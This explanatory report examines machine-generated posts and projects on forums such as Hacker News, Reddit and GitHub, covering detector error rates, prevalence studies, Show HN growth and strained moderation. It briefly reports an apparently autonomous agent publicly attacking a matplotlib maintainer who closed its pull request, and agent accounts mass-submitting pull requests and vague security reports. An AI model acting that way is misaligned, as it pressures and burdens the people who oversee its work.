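# Machine-generated posts and projects on online forums: how much there is and how sites can moderate it

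## What is being posted, and what can a site do about it?

Online forums are websites where members post links, questions, comments and things they have made, and where other members reply and vote. For most of their history, even a bad post took its author some time to write, and working software took much longer. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a passable comment in seconds. Agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps, can build a program, upload it and announce it, sometimes without anyone looking at the result. Forums and project platforms (places where people publish, show or contribute to software and other works) now have to decide how to handle these posts and projects.

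Content is machine-generated if an AI model wrote or built most of it, regardless of who posts it. It is AI-assisted if a person made it and used a model for part of the work, such as editing, translation or fixing a bug. The distinction is blurry, and much of the disagreement over forum rules is about content that could fit either definition.

### How forums and project platforms sort what people post

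Hacker News is a discussion site for programmers, owned and funded by the startup investor Y Combinator. New stories go onto a page of latest arrivals, and members who visit that page can upvote them. The basic ranking formula, given in the site's FAQ, divides a story's points by a power of the time since its submission. The FAQ doesn't specify the power, but if it were 2, a two-hour-old story would need four times the points of a one-hour-old story to rank level with it. A story that gets no early votes therefore sinks, and few people see it afterwards. Flags (members' reports that a post does not belong), anti-abuse software and moderators can also push a story down.

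Hacker News members earn reputation points, called karma, that roughly equal the upvotes on their posts minus the downvotes. Karma unlocks moderation powers but does not raise the ranking of a member's later posts. Members need 30 points to flag and 501 to downvote, according to Wikipedia's *Hacker News* article. Enough flags can hide a post from ordinary view, but members who disagree with the flags can vouch for the post and restore it.

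Show HN is a section of Hacker News for "something you've made that other people can play with", according to the site's *Show HN* rules. Each post enters a separate queue and reaches the main Show page only after it has collected a few points. The votes are uninformative unless someone reads the queue and tries the projects.

Reddit works similarly but is divided into thousands of communities called subreddits. According to Reddit's content policy, users create and run these communities, and some serve as volunteer moderators who enforce each community's own rules. Visitors without an account see posts ranked by default by upvotes minus downvotes over a period of time, according to Tom's Guide's *What Is Reddit and How to Use It*. New Reddit users can upvote and downvote immediately, whereas new Hacker News users have to earn the ability to downvote.

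On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, no comparable crowd of voters screens contributions before they reach a project's maintainers. Anyone can copy a public project, change the copy and submit a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the original. According to GitHub's *Pull requests* page, open-source projects favour this arrangement because it makes things easier for new contributors and lets people work without coordinating in advance. The maintainers, often volunteers, must then review each proposal. Hacker News readers can ignore a dull story, but a pull request stays open until a maintainer deals with it.

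### Five cases that people confuse

Complaints about "bots" or "AI slop" lump together at least five different things, and a rule that suits one of them can fail to cover another or punish people it wasn't meant for.

When a member who is unsure of her English uses ChatGPT to fix the grammar in a comment, the comment is AI-assisted, but the thoughts are hers. Hacker News bars such AI-edited comments along with generated ones. Its moderator Daniel Gackle, who posts as dang, explained in March 2026 that the clause on editing was meant to protect such people, because he had seen many of them get flamed for sounding like a machine. Members objected, and one asked whether looking up a synonym with an AI model would count. Another pointed out that readers don't notice successful light edits, so the comments they resent may be a small minority of those a model has helped write. Nobody in the thread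 had numbers, but the reasoning is sound, because readers' complaints are a biased sample. Gackle agreed that the clause should be applied cautiously.

The same clause covers a different act, pasting generated text, in which a person asks a model for a comment or an article and posts the result. Readers of a discussion site then can't tell what the poster thinks. A Hacker News member who had reviewed hundreds of AI-written documents at work said that a mistake in the text might show that the author misunderstood the subject, or only that the author had not proofread. Human verification, which checks that a person is behind the account, doesn't prevent this because a person is doing the posting. A rule about comments can also leave out generated articles. As late as July 2026, dang wrote that the site had no matching rule for the articles that members link to.

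Some posts announce vibe-coded projects, which are software that a person made by instructing an AI model, with little or no reading of the code. The person may write the announcement unaided and answer every question, so a ban on generated text would not apply. A ban on generated code would, but it would also exclude useful software. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is driving a boom in modestly successful software projects*, counted new add-ons for NVDA, a program that reads the screen aloud for blind users. Slightly more than twice as many passed a thousand downloads in 2025–26 as in 2022–24, though the number passing ten thousand did not change. Goedecke found the same pattern in several other catalogues, but not in Google's app store or among WordPress plugins. These comparisons between periods do not identify which add-ons a model wrote, but coding agents are the obvious candidate to explain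 the increase, so a ban on generated code would probably exclude some of these add-ons.

An agent that builds and posts by itself raises problems that a human vibe-coder does not. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the pull request. The account then posted a link to a blog article that accused him of prejudice and of harming the project. In recounting the incident, Willison (2026) thought it looked like something an agent running on OpenClaw, a freely available program for autonomous agents, might do unprompted, but added that a person could easily have ordered it. The operator later contacted Shambaugh. Closing the pull request kept the code out of matplotlib but did not stop the account from continuing its activity elsewhere.

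A flat cap on pull requests could slow some agents, but it could also block useful work. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that the account "Kai Gritun", which an agent ran, opened 103 pull requests across 95 projects within two weeks of its creation, or about seven a day. Maintainers accepted several of them. In *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026), the maintainer of a set of Perl libraries describes having an AI model propose changes to 20 projects, then reviewing and merging 575 of them, or about 27 a day. Some fixed security holes and memory leaks that had been there for years. A cap tight enough to slow Kai Gritun could block this work first, unless it made an exception for people working on their own projects. It also wouldn't stop agents that send something other than code. Maintainers told Axios' *AI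 agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that AI-written reports of security flaws were filling their inboxes, and that many were vague and described no real error.

Commercial networks of fake accounts are older than language models, and paid human writers may still produce some of their posts. These networks now have more to gain from posting on Reddit, because chatbots draw on it for their answers and a planted recommendation can reach people who never open the site. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that sellers of peptides (short proteins that some people take as experimental drugs) and of hormone therapy had been covertly spamming r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and self-experimentation. In response, the moderators banned all new posts about either subject, which also prevented honest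 members from posting questions about them there.

Restrictions on new accounts would not have caught a careful company either, because it could have bought old ones. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) describes brands doing this, and cites a vendor's price of two cents an upvote. At that price, the roughly twenty votes that lift a post into the range chatbots quote would cost about 40 cents. A vendor's price list is weak evidence that the votes survive, and Reddit removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026).

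One case can also turn into another within a day. A forum moderator described an example to the advice site computer etiquette (*community forum moderation*, 2026). The moderator had taken down a new member's post about a project because it read as generated. The member protested, and soon a group of new accounts appeared, all taking the member's side. The moderator had a rule for the text but needed a different one for the new accounts.

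### Detectors and their two kinds of error

To enforce a rule about machine-generated text, a site needs a way to identify it. A detector is software that estimates whether text is machine-generated, usually as a score, and the site chooses the score above which it will act. The detector's true positive rate is the share of machine-generated items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-made items it wrongly flags. Raising the cut-off lowers both rates, so a site that wants fewer false accusations has to let more generated text through.

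The harm done by false positives depends on prevalence, the share of items on the site that are machine-generated. Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and a forum receives 1,000 comments, of which 100 are generated. The detector flags 90 of those and 9 of the 900 human comments, so one flag in eleven is wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 are generated, the same detector flags 9 of them and about 10 of the 990 human comments, so more than half of the flagged comments were written by people.

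Both rates also depend on what the site counts as machine-generated. Flagging the member who used AI to tidy her grammar is a false positive if the site counts her post as human-written, but a correct detection if its rule bars AI editing.

Some sites already rely on such software. In July, the EA Forum (2026), the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, began automatically labelling posts based on their scores from a detector called Pangram. It had first asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some disclosed it unnecessarily, while others posted low-effort generated text with a note claiming that they had edited it substantially. Pangram handles the second problem better than voluntary disclosure can. But a text detector doesn't help when a person writes an honest description of a vibe-coded program, or when a company pays a person to write fake praise.

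### The question put to Hacker News in March 2026

By early 2026, generated projects were overwhelming Show HN. In February, dang said that he and his fellow moderator, tomhow, were discussing what to do and did not yet know. At the start of March, he asked the members for advice. He wrote that many of the new Show HNs were little more than generated code with a generated description. He did not want to exclude generated projects, since some were good and he saw no obvious way to do it. He had earlier suggested that people publish their exchanges with the AI model next to the project, but he thought the objections were solid, namely that a project seldom comes out of a single prompt and that the full record would be too noisy to add much.

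Further down the thread, dang added that the site should welcome new users and teach them to contribute well. A member called imiric asked which users he meant, and whether he wanted to treat bots as human users. imiric argued that automated accounts (accounts that software runs without a person approving each post) would soon write the comments, build the projects and submit the Show HNs with no human involvement. imiric opposed treating bots as human users and said that sites that wanted to stay human would have to block machine-generated content completely, or at least filter and categorise it so that people could ignore it. imiric conceded that whatever a site decided would alienate some of its existing human members.

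dang had asked about people who show vibe-coded projects, while imiric, who expected people to eventually drop out of the process, was asking about agents. That forecast may be right, but answering imiric's question does not settle dang's, because a site that refuses every bot can still have a queue full of generated projects submitted by real people.

Together, dang's question, imiric's reply and the other members' suggestions cover the main responses now open to a site. One is to admit bots as members. Hacker News has admitted one for years, whoishiring, which posts the monthly thread of job advertisements. In 2025 dang named it as the only exception to the site's long-standing refusal of bots. Admitting more bots would give agents declared accounts that readers could recognise. Because this measure applies to accounts, it would not affect people who paste machine-generated text into their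 own posts.

A ban can apply to text, projects or accounts. imiric's complete block would cover all three. Another member in the thread wanted to ban only fully automated comments and accounts, and to allow generated projects with a tag in the title. Such a tag is a label, a visible mark showing that AI made something or runs an account. A label leaves the post in place, but readers can see that AI was involved or filter the post out. A third member wanted to go further and move AI projects into their own section, "Vibe HN", with separate voting.

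Posting limits restrict how often people can post, and often take into account the account's age or standing. They apply to human and machine-written posts alike, so they need no detector. The member maxbond proposed allowing each person one Show HN per week, held in a queue until enough experienced members had approved it. Reviewers would need accounts perhaps a year old, to make it harder for people to approve their own work from a second account. That would stop a hurried amateur, but a company that buys old accounts, as Novaknown describes, could use them to approve its own posts.

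## How much of what is posted is made by machines?

Nobody has a complete count of machine-generated material on any large forum. For text, the most careful studies, which cover Reddit up to late 2025, found few machine-like comments in most communities and monthly peaks of several per cent in some. For projects, the best evidence is the number of Show HN posts, which rose about fivefold between late 2022 and the summer of 2026. That number does not measure how much of the code was written by machines.

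### Correcting the share that a detector flags

Because detectors make both kinds of error, the share of posts that one flags is not the prevalence. The flagged share is the sum of two parts: the prevalence times the true positive rate, and the remaining share of posts times the false positive rate. Solving for the prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

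Suppose a detector flags 8% of a forum's comments, and it has a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 3%. The share of comments that are machine-generated is then (8 − 3) / (85 − 3), or about 6%. Out of 1,000 comments, about 61 are machine-generated, and the detector flags 52 of them. It also flags 28 of the 939 human comments, for a total of 80.

When generated posts are rare, the estimated prevalence depends heavily on the detector's false positive rate. If the rate in this example were 1%, the same 8% flagged would mean a prevalence of 8.3%. If it were 5%, the prevalence would be under 4%, and if it were 8%, there might be no generated comments. Researchers therefore need to know how often the detector wrongly flags human writing of the kind they are studying. They can estimate this by running it on text from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, since people wrote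 nearly all of it.

In *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), Pew Research Center ran an open version of Pangram, the detector that the EA Forum uses, on 490,000 English-language web pages. It found significant signs of AI in about 1.1% of pages at .com addresses in 2021 and 2022, and in 9.35% in early 2026. Assuming that all the pages flagged in 2021 and 2022 were false positives, the prevalence in 2026 was about 8.4% if the detector catches every generated page and 9.9% if it catches 85% of them. The correction changes the estimate little because the flagged share in 2026 is almost nine times the baseline. It also assumes that people's own writing hasn't come to resemble a chatbot's since 2022.

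### Machine-like comments on Reddit

In *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli collected 38 million comments posted to 51 large subreddits between January 2022 and December 2024. Detectors do badly on short text, so the researchers kept only the 9.03 million comments, just under a quarter, that had at least 250 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). They scored these with Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a language model's word probabilities to estimate how likely a text is to be machine-generated, and counted a comment as generated only if that probability was at least 99%.

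The results differed greatly between communities. The monthly flagged share never rose above 1.28% in r/politics. It peaked at 3.13% in r/funny, 6.33% in r/askscience, 7.69% in r/malefashionadvice and 8.46% in r/teenagers, all in 2023. The researchers found very little in r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth. They suggest that people who come to argue want to express their own views, while people answering factual questions can save effort by using a chatbot. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask the posters about their reasons.

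The highest of these peaks, in r/teenagers, is also the most doubtful. Fast-DetectGPT flagged comments posted there before ChatGPT was released. The researchers read some of them and found repetitive text without punctuation, which they attribute to older text generators. But teenagers can write that way themselves, and false positives seem a simpler explanation for the comments from 2022. In most other subreddits, the first measurable rise came in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, as expected if the detector was picking up real use.

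The flagged share kept climbing after that rise until about September 2023, then stayed fairly steady apart from another increase in early 2024. Among users who had commented more than once, on average no more than about 2% had any flagged comments, and between 10% and 40% of those users' comments were machine-like. An account with a fifth of its comments flagged looks more like a person who sometimes pastes in a chatbot's answer than an automated account. This is only a guess, because the strict threshold could have missed most of what a bot wrote.

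La Cava and colleagues also compared votes on comments flagged as machine-like with votes on unflagged ones, using every subreddit and month with at least 50 of each. Of the 102 comparisons, 76 showed no consistent difference. In 25 of the other 26, the flagged comments had higher scores. Ten of these came from r/relationship_advice, where the average effect size was 0.28, meaning that a randomly chosen flagged comment scored higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one 28 percentage points more often than it scored lower. The flagged comments were also longer, averaging 339 words in support communities against 265 for the others. The vote comparison did not adjust for length, topic or the author's popularity, so readers may have been rewarding longer answers.

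These shares are probably too low for the comments studied, because a 99% threshold misses a lot of generated text. Lowering it to 95% doubled the estimate. Some of the additional comments must be generated, but others may be false positives, and the formula cannot separate them without both error rates on Reddit comments. The share could be different among the three-quarters of comments that were too short to score.

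An older estimate, by Sun and colleagues, is similar. La Cava and colleagues report it as about 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024. Eleven of those 31 months came before ChatGPT's release. If the sample had the same number of posts from each month and none of the early ones were generated, the later share would be nearly 4%. The same work found about 40% among news contributions on the publishing site Medium and the question site Quora, so the share on one site is a poor guide to the share on another. Both figures are now more than two years old.

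### Did machines take over the answers?

The more recent *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares 26 communities where people ask for practical information, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of posts in the informational communities rose by about 5% relative to the hobby ones, and the margin of error excludes a fall of more than 3.4%. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested whether generated posts had replaced human ones, since post counts alone would not show this.

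They sampled up to 100 posts and 100 comments per community per month from 2021–22 and 2024–25, and scored those that were long enough. They averaged the detector's scores rather than classifying each item as human or machine-generated, then tested whether the average in informational communities had changed relative to the average in hobby communities. If a detector scores human writing in r/immigration too high, for example, it does so in both periods, so subtracting the earlier average from the later one removes the error.

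To turn scores into shares, the researchers took 300 real posts from before ChatGPT and had four AI models write matching posts. GPT-4o's posts scored an average of 2.48 units higher than the human ones. The average score in the informational communities rose by 0.053 units relative to the hobby communities, and dividing 0.053 by 2.48 gives 2.1%. The same calculation gives 3.4% with GLM-5.2, a 2026 model whose posts are harder to detect. The share of machine-written posts had therefore increased by roughly 2 to 3 percentage points more in the informational communities than in the hobby communities.

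This result is indirect. The average score fell in both groups, and the whole estimated increase comes from the larger fall in the hobby communities. The share of posts long enough to score also changed, especially in hobby communities. Ibrahim and Zaki got the same result after adjusting for length, but they could not adjust for posts that were too short in both periods.

Comments in informational communities showed no extra rise relative to those in hobby communities. Fast-DetectGPT gave a relative fall of 5.7 percentage points, and a second detector, Binoculars, gave a fall of less than one point, with a margin of error that includes zero. This is decent evidence that older models had not taken over the answers in informational communities in particular, but it is much weaker evidence for newer models. When comparing a comment by GLM-5.2 with one by a person, Binoculars scores the GLM-5.2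 comment as more machine-like about 70% of the time and Fast-DetectGPT does so about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The comparison also can't measure the total amount of machine-generated content. If machines wrote a tenth of the new comments in both r/legaladvice and r/knitting, the two increases would cancel and the result would be zero. Ibrahim and Zaki say they have not estimated how much machine-generated content exists.

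### Why detector companies' figures are weaker evidence

Pangram, which makes the detector of the same name, has published more recent site-wide figures from a browser extension it launched in April 2026, which scores posts as people scroll past them. PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* describes the sample of 1,002,627 posts from five sites, which counts each post once and leaves out anything under 50 words. On Reddit, Pangram classed 3% of posts of 50 to 250 words and 13% of longer ones as fully AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. Replies were 98% human-written. LinkedIn had the highest shares, at 30% of the shorter posts and 41% of the longer ones.

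The sample is large, but it covers only posts seen by people who had installed an AI detector and agreed to share their data. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, says the figures are probably a lower bound because these people are more likely to block accounts that post generated text. The figures could just as easily be too high, since people who see many generated posts have more reason to install a detector. Pangram sells the detector, and the false positive rate of about one in 10,000 is its own estimate.

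That rate matters most for the lower figures. If the detector wrongly flagged 3% of human posts on Reddit, the estimate for short posts would fall from 3% to zero, while the estimate for long posts would fall only from 13% to about 12%, assuming that the detector catches 85% of generated posts. The finding that long posts are more often generated than short ones is therefore more reliable than the estimate for short posts.

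Figures for the whole web are often higher, and people sometimes quote them as if they described forums. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate by the marketing firm Graphite that AI has written about half of new articles since early 2025. In a July 2026 sample of web pages, Pew Research Center found signs of AI in 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release. Pew's 9.35% for .com pages is much lower partly because that sample also includes pages from before ChatGPT. Neither Graphite nor Pew set out to measure replies on discussion sites.

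### Comments by new accounts on Hacker News

The available evidence on Hacker News comments is indirect. In February 2026, Marginalia's *New accounts on HN 10x more likely to use EM-dashes* compared about 700 recent comments from the whole site with about 700 from newly registered accounts. Long dashes, arrows and similar symbols, which chatbots use often, appeared in 1.83% of the site-wide comments and 17.47% of those from new accounts, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

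The symbols can serve as a crude detector in the formula. Suppose that people with new accounts use them as rarely as everyone else, so that the false positive rate is 1.83%. The formula then implies that about 16% of the new accounts' comments are generated if every generated comment contains such a symbol, and more if some don't. But new members may use the symbols more often for other reasons, such as announcing a product in polished prose or using a model only to correct their English. The gap is a good reason to suspect generated comments from new accounts, but the 16% shouldn't be taken as a measurement of them.

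### The growth of Show HN

Counting projects is easier, since each Show HN post has "Show HN" in its title. King (2026), in *Show HN by the Numbers*, downloaded all 188,085 of these posts from 2012 to April 2026. Members posted about 10,000 a year from 2012 to 2019, 15,000 in 2020, when the first Covid lockdowns kept people at home, and 28,302 in 2025, or about 2,400 a month. Cnops (2026), in *Is Show HN Dead?*, counted 4,800 in January 2026, which was 15.2% of all stories on Hacker News that month.

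After building some things with language models, Pete Goldsmith noticed more Show HN posts. He checked the numbers and found that the monthly count had more than doubled in a year, according to Santo's *The shovelware cometh*. Santo adds that the true number of new projects is probably higher, since many people promote theirs without the Show HN label.

In August 2026, a Hacker News member called beekthos reported that Show HN had grown from 805 posts a month in late 2022 to 4,199, and from 3.2% of all submissions to 13.4%. The growth had lasted, though the new figure is somewhat below the January one. By August the moderators had restricted Show HN posts from new accounts, and dang linked a dip in March to that change, according to Krebs in *Scoring Show HN submissions for AI design patterns*. Counts since March therefore measure only the posts the site let through, which may be fewer than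 people wanted to make.

More posts meant less attention for each. Cnops found that 37.2% of Show HN posts in January 2026 stayed at one point, against 26.2% of other posts. A post starts with one point, so roughly 1,800 projects that month got no net support from other members. In earlier years, Show HN posts had done better than ordinary ones on this measure. At busy times, a new post stayed on the first page of the Show HN section for an estimated 2.9 hours. The average post drew 3.1 comments. Low scores were common before the surge too, and King found a median of 2 points across all years. The decline since then doesn't prove that projects have become worse, because spreading the same number of readers over more posts would reduce the votes for each even if quality had not changed.

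### What the projects look like

Krebs tried to measure AI use more directly, by examining the projects' web pages. Designers had told him that the signs of an AI-generated page include coloured borders on the edges of boxes, a particular purple, and rows of identical cards with an icon on top. He wrote a program that opened each page and checked its code for these patterns, without asking a model to judge how the page looked. In April 2026, he scored 500 pages. AI Productivity's *One in Five Show HN Projects Uses 5+ AI Design Clichés* reports that 67% showed detectable signs of AI design and 21% had five or more of the patterns. Krebs later repeated the exercise on about 1,000 pages with 16 patterns.

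After checking results by hand, Krebs put the false positive rate at perhaps 5–10%. That rate seems to measure how often the program wrongly detects a pattern, since Krebs doesn't describe testing it on pages known to be human-made. The rate therefore can't be used in the prevalence formula. Krebs also acknowledges that one pattern doesn't make a page AI-generated, and that before AI every page looked like Bootstrap, a popular set of ready-made page styles. Running the program on Show HN pages from 2021 would show how common the patterns were before chatbots, as Pew's early samples do for text.

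Even a perfect test of page design would not show how the program behind the page was written. A developer who dislikes design work may write every line of a database by hand and let a model produce the page that advertises it. hubraumhugo (2026) posted these results to Hacker News under the title *Show HN submissions tripled and are now mostly vibe-coded*, which goes well beyond them. The results show that many projects have pages in a style that models often produce, but not how many of the projects are vibe-coded.

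### What the rise in volume shows about AI

The number of Show HN posts could rise because people are building more, or because more people treat Show HN as a place to advertise. King thinks it is probably both. Layoffs could also have given programmers more time for their own projects. People may also now use the Show HN label for projects they would once have posted as ordinary stories.

The site's total helps to test this last possibility, relabelling. The August figures on Hacker News imply about 25,000 submissions a month in late 2022 and about 31,000 in 2026, which fits beekthos's statement that the site grew only 1.3-fold. Submissions other than Show HN rose from about 24,000 to about 27,000. If relabelling explained most of the growth in Show HN, they should have fallen, unless something else had replaced the relabelled posts. The total also shows that Hacker News has not had a general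 flood of visible submissions. There could still have been a flood of posts that filters or moderators removed, because the total counts only listed posts.

The timing of the rise is the better argument that AI caused it, though a change after ChatGPT's release proves little by itself. Ibrahim and Zaki found that posts in six subreddits for casual questions, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell by 18% relative to hobby communities after the release. These subreddits had already been shrinking at about 18% a year for at least five years, so the fall is weak evidence that people turned to chatbots. Show HN had no such earlier trend, and its volume was flat from 2012 to 2019. Its jump in 2020 shows that events unrelated to AI can raise the number of posts by half within a year, but the rise since late 2022 is far larger.

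The growth also sped up late. In September 2025, Santo was impressed by the programmer Mike Judge's argument that if AI made developers so productive, there should be a surge of new apps and games. There was no such surge at the time. But the January 2026 count was about double the monthly average for 2025, and the increase came as coding agents were becoming able to build whole projects. No other explanation fits that timing as well, so AI is probably the main cause of the recent growth.

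These counts still don't show what share of projects is machine-generated. About 3,400 of the 4,199 posts, or 81%, are above Show HN's earlier level of 805 a month. The generated share could be lower than 81%, because some of the additional posts may be hand-built projects whose makers wanted publicity. It could also be higher, because many of the people who would have posted anyway now use coding agents too. The counts also don't separate people who post their own vibe-coded projects from agents that post by themselves.

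Counting posts about AI doesn't show how many were made by machines either. beekthos presented the August figures under the title "How much of Hacker News is AI?", and several readers expected the share of posts that AI had written. The main count was of titles containing the word "AI", which made up 14.4% of all new titles in 2026 and 19.8% of those on Show HN. Such a count can include articles about AI that people wrote by hand and miss generated programs whose titles don't mention AI.

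### Attempts to register accounts

Automated accounts are harder to count than posts, because a site may turn many of them away before they post anything. Szell (2026), an administrator of datasci.social, reported on 30 August that attempted sign-ups there by AI bots had risen by more than 1,000% in recent weeks. The site is one of the many independently run servers that make up the social network Mastodon.

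Szell did not say how many attempts there were or how they were attributed to bots. An increase from two attempts a day to 22 on a small server would fit the description. The figure also does not show how many of the bots got in. It does show that the work of keeping them out can multiply within weeks, even where members see no change in what people post.

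## Why do votes and volunteer moderators stop working when posting is cheap?

Voting may be failing on Show HN because there are too many projects for people to get through. Readers are supposed to upvote the good posts so that the rest sink, without anyone else's help. In a March 2026 thread on the subject, a member called tempestn asked why this was failing and suggested that the number of projects might be the reason. dang replied that he thought it was.

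### How effort used to limit what people posted

Until recently, a working program usually took weeks or months to build, and few people spent that long on something they didn't care about. maxbond argued in the same thread that this effort had kept out careless projects and limited submissions to a number the members could handle. Another member, jgraham, added that readers could once assume that a reasonable-looking project came from someone who had worked hard to understand a problem, so they could expect to learn something by discussing it. Now an agent can turn an idea and a plan into a project that looks just as reasonable, but a person still needs a lot of time to find out whether it is any good, so checking a project can take more work than generating it.

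Language models have also made reviews and posts much easier to produce, according to *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026), but reading one takes as long as before.

Members of the Show HN thread disagreed about whether there was a flood. One, adampunk, estimated that about a dozen projects had reached the front page in the past week, which seemed manageable. Another answered that the flood was in the queue of new posts, where the latest 30 had arrived within two hours. adampunk looked there and noticed only two projects that seemed generated, along with a lot of scam blog posts. The front page is a poor place to look for the problem because it holds the same number of posts however many people submit, and its readers can't see the good projects that never reached it.

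### A worked example of a crowded queue

As an invented example, suppose that readers open posts in a site's queue of new posts 3,000 times a day, and that a post must be opened 10 times to be judged fairly. The readers can then judge 300 posts a day.

If people submit 100 posts a day and 20 are good, readers can judge every post and find all 20. Suppose agents then make posting easier, and people submit 600 posts a day, of which 30 are good. Readers can judge only half of the 600. If that half is chosen at random, they find about 15 good posts, which is fewer than before even though more good posts were submitted.

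Once the queue is over capacity, the number of good posts found is:

good posts found = posts that readers can judge × share of posts that are good

In the crowded queue, readers find 300 × 5%, or 15, good posts. To find 20 again, they would need 40 good posts among the 600. dang defended generated projects partly by saying that some of them are good. In this example 10 of the 500 additional posts are good, but that is only 2%, so the additional posts lower the overall share of good posts and readers find fewer of them. Dividing the looks evenly wouldn't help, because each post would get only five, too few for a fair verdict.

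Moderators' time is limited too. A volunteer who has an hour a day and needs two minutes per post can check 30 posts a day, whether 40 or 400 arrive.

### What the example leaves out

Readers can reject an obviously bad post in fewer than ten looks. If two were enough, the 570 bad posts would take 1,140 looks and the 30 good ones 300. The total of 1,440 is less than half the looks readers have available, so they would find every good post. The damage depends on how hard it is to tell bad posts from good ones, as well as on how many bad posts there are. Generated projects are numerous, and the bad ones are hard to spot because a model can give a worthless program a tidy web page and a confident description.

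Readers of real forums were already missing posts before AI made the problem worse, whereas the example starts from a queue in which readers find everything. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) covers a period in which people submitted 5,000 articles to Hacker News and only 1,500 reached the top ranking. On Reddit, members overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them, according to research by Eric Gilbert reviewed in *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018).

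Votes worked fairly well on articles that got attention. In the 2015 study, the correlation between an article's score and its estimated quality was 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 in five subreddits, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings matched perfectly. The study estimated quality from the votes themselves, after correcting for how visible each article was, so the estimates measure what readers would have liked and not whether an article was accurate. Still, they suggest that the weak point is getting enough people to look at a post.

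Readers may also change their behaviour when good posts become hard to find. Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity*, model this as a game. Producers choose whether to put effort into making something good. Readers choose whether to put effort into searching for good items or to pick at random. Over time, both groups shift towards whichever choice benefits them more.

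Take one of the cases they simulate, with 20 items and readers who have time for 10. Searching pays best when exactly 10 of the items are good, because a searcher then reads all 10 while a random reader gets about five. If a good item is worth one unit more than a bad one, searching gains at most five units. It costs 10 in this case, so readers give it up. Good items then get no more views than bad ones, and producers stop making them. In general, this collapse is the only possible outcome when

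m × s × (1 − s) × d < c

where m is the number of items, s is the share of them that a reader has time for, d is the extra value of a good item and c is the cost of searching. In another of their cases, d is 3 and c is 2. Searching can then gain 15 units for a cost of 2, and good and bad content survive side by side.

The producers' rewards don't appear in this condition, so more karma for good posts would not save a site whose readers have stopped looking for them, but making the search easier would. The result is theoretical, though, and the model isn't built to represent a flood of posts, since it keeps the number of producers fixed. It also assumes that searching takes the same effort however many items there are, whereas anyone searching the Show HN queue has more to go through when more people post.

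### Why early posts have an advantage

Early votes also affect which posts get looked at, because they make a post easier to see. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, measured the effect of a single vote on Reddit with a program that randomly gave new posts one upvote, one downvote or no vote. They collected 93,019 posts between September 2013 and January 2014 and checked the scores four days later, excluding the program's own vote. The upvote raised the final score by 11% on average and the chance of reaching 2,000 points by about a quarter. The downvote lowered the score by 5%.

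These effects are too small to turn a dull post into a popular one, and an upvote did not reliably help comments. A downvote hurt comments much more than posts, lowering comments' final scores by 37% on average. Because the program assigned the votes at random, differences in quality can't explain the results.

Votes can also favor early comments over better ones. Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024), in *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, studied 3.16 million comments replying to posts in 11 mental health subreddits. They had ChatGPT-4 rate each comment from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including relevance, empathy and practical advice, and averaged the ratings. Comments from the first half hour after a post scored lower than those from the next half hour, yet the earliest comments received the largest share of the upvotes.

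Some of that advantage comes from being there longer. To account for this, Ye and colleagues simulated voters who arrived at a steady rate and chose at random among the comments already posted. Early comments also did well in the simulation, but not as well as they did on Reddit, probably because on Reddit they also sat higher on the page. Reddit added to the effect by placing the older of two comments first when their scores were tied. Under this order, the top tenth of comments had worse ratings than the next tenth, but they had better ratings when the researchers broke ties at random.

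In ChatGPT's ratings, the top comment under a post averaged 5.63 and the best-rated comment averaged 7.83, which is 39% higher. Re-ranking could therefore raise the top comment's average rating by at most 39%. A person asking for help may judge replies differently from ChatGPT. For example, someone in distress may reasonably prefer a short, kind reply right away to a better one hours later.

AskHistorians is a subreddit where experts answer questions about history. Sarah Gilbert (2026), one of its moderators, explains in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* that a good answer takes time to write, while Reddit's voting favours whatever has been up longest. The moderators therefore make readers wait, removing jokes, bare links and short answers, even correct ones, so that these posts don't collect the votes before an expert has finished writing. They remove Holocaust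 denial for a similar reason, because a lie takes less time to write than its refutation.

The moderators apply the same approach to machine-generated answers, but these are harder to sort. Answers written quickly used to be short, so a moderator could often reject them at a glance. A model can produce a thousand words with dates and names within a minute of the question, and somebody who knows the period has to read them. Gilbert writes that the moderators used to spend their time judging expertise and now also have to judge whether a person wrote the answer. They are volunteers and have to fit the extra checking into the same hours.

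### Fake votes and the closure of Digg

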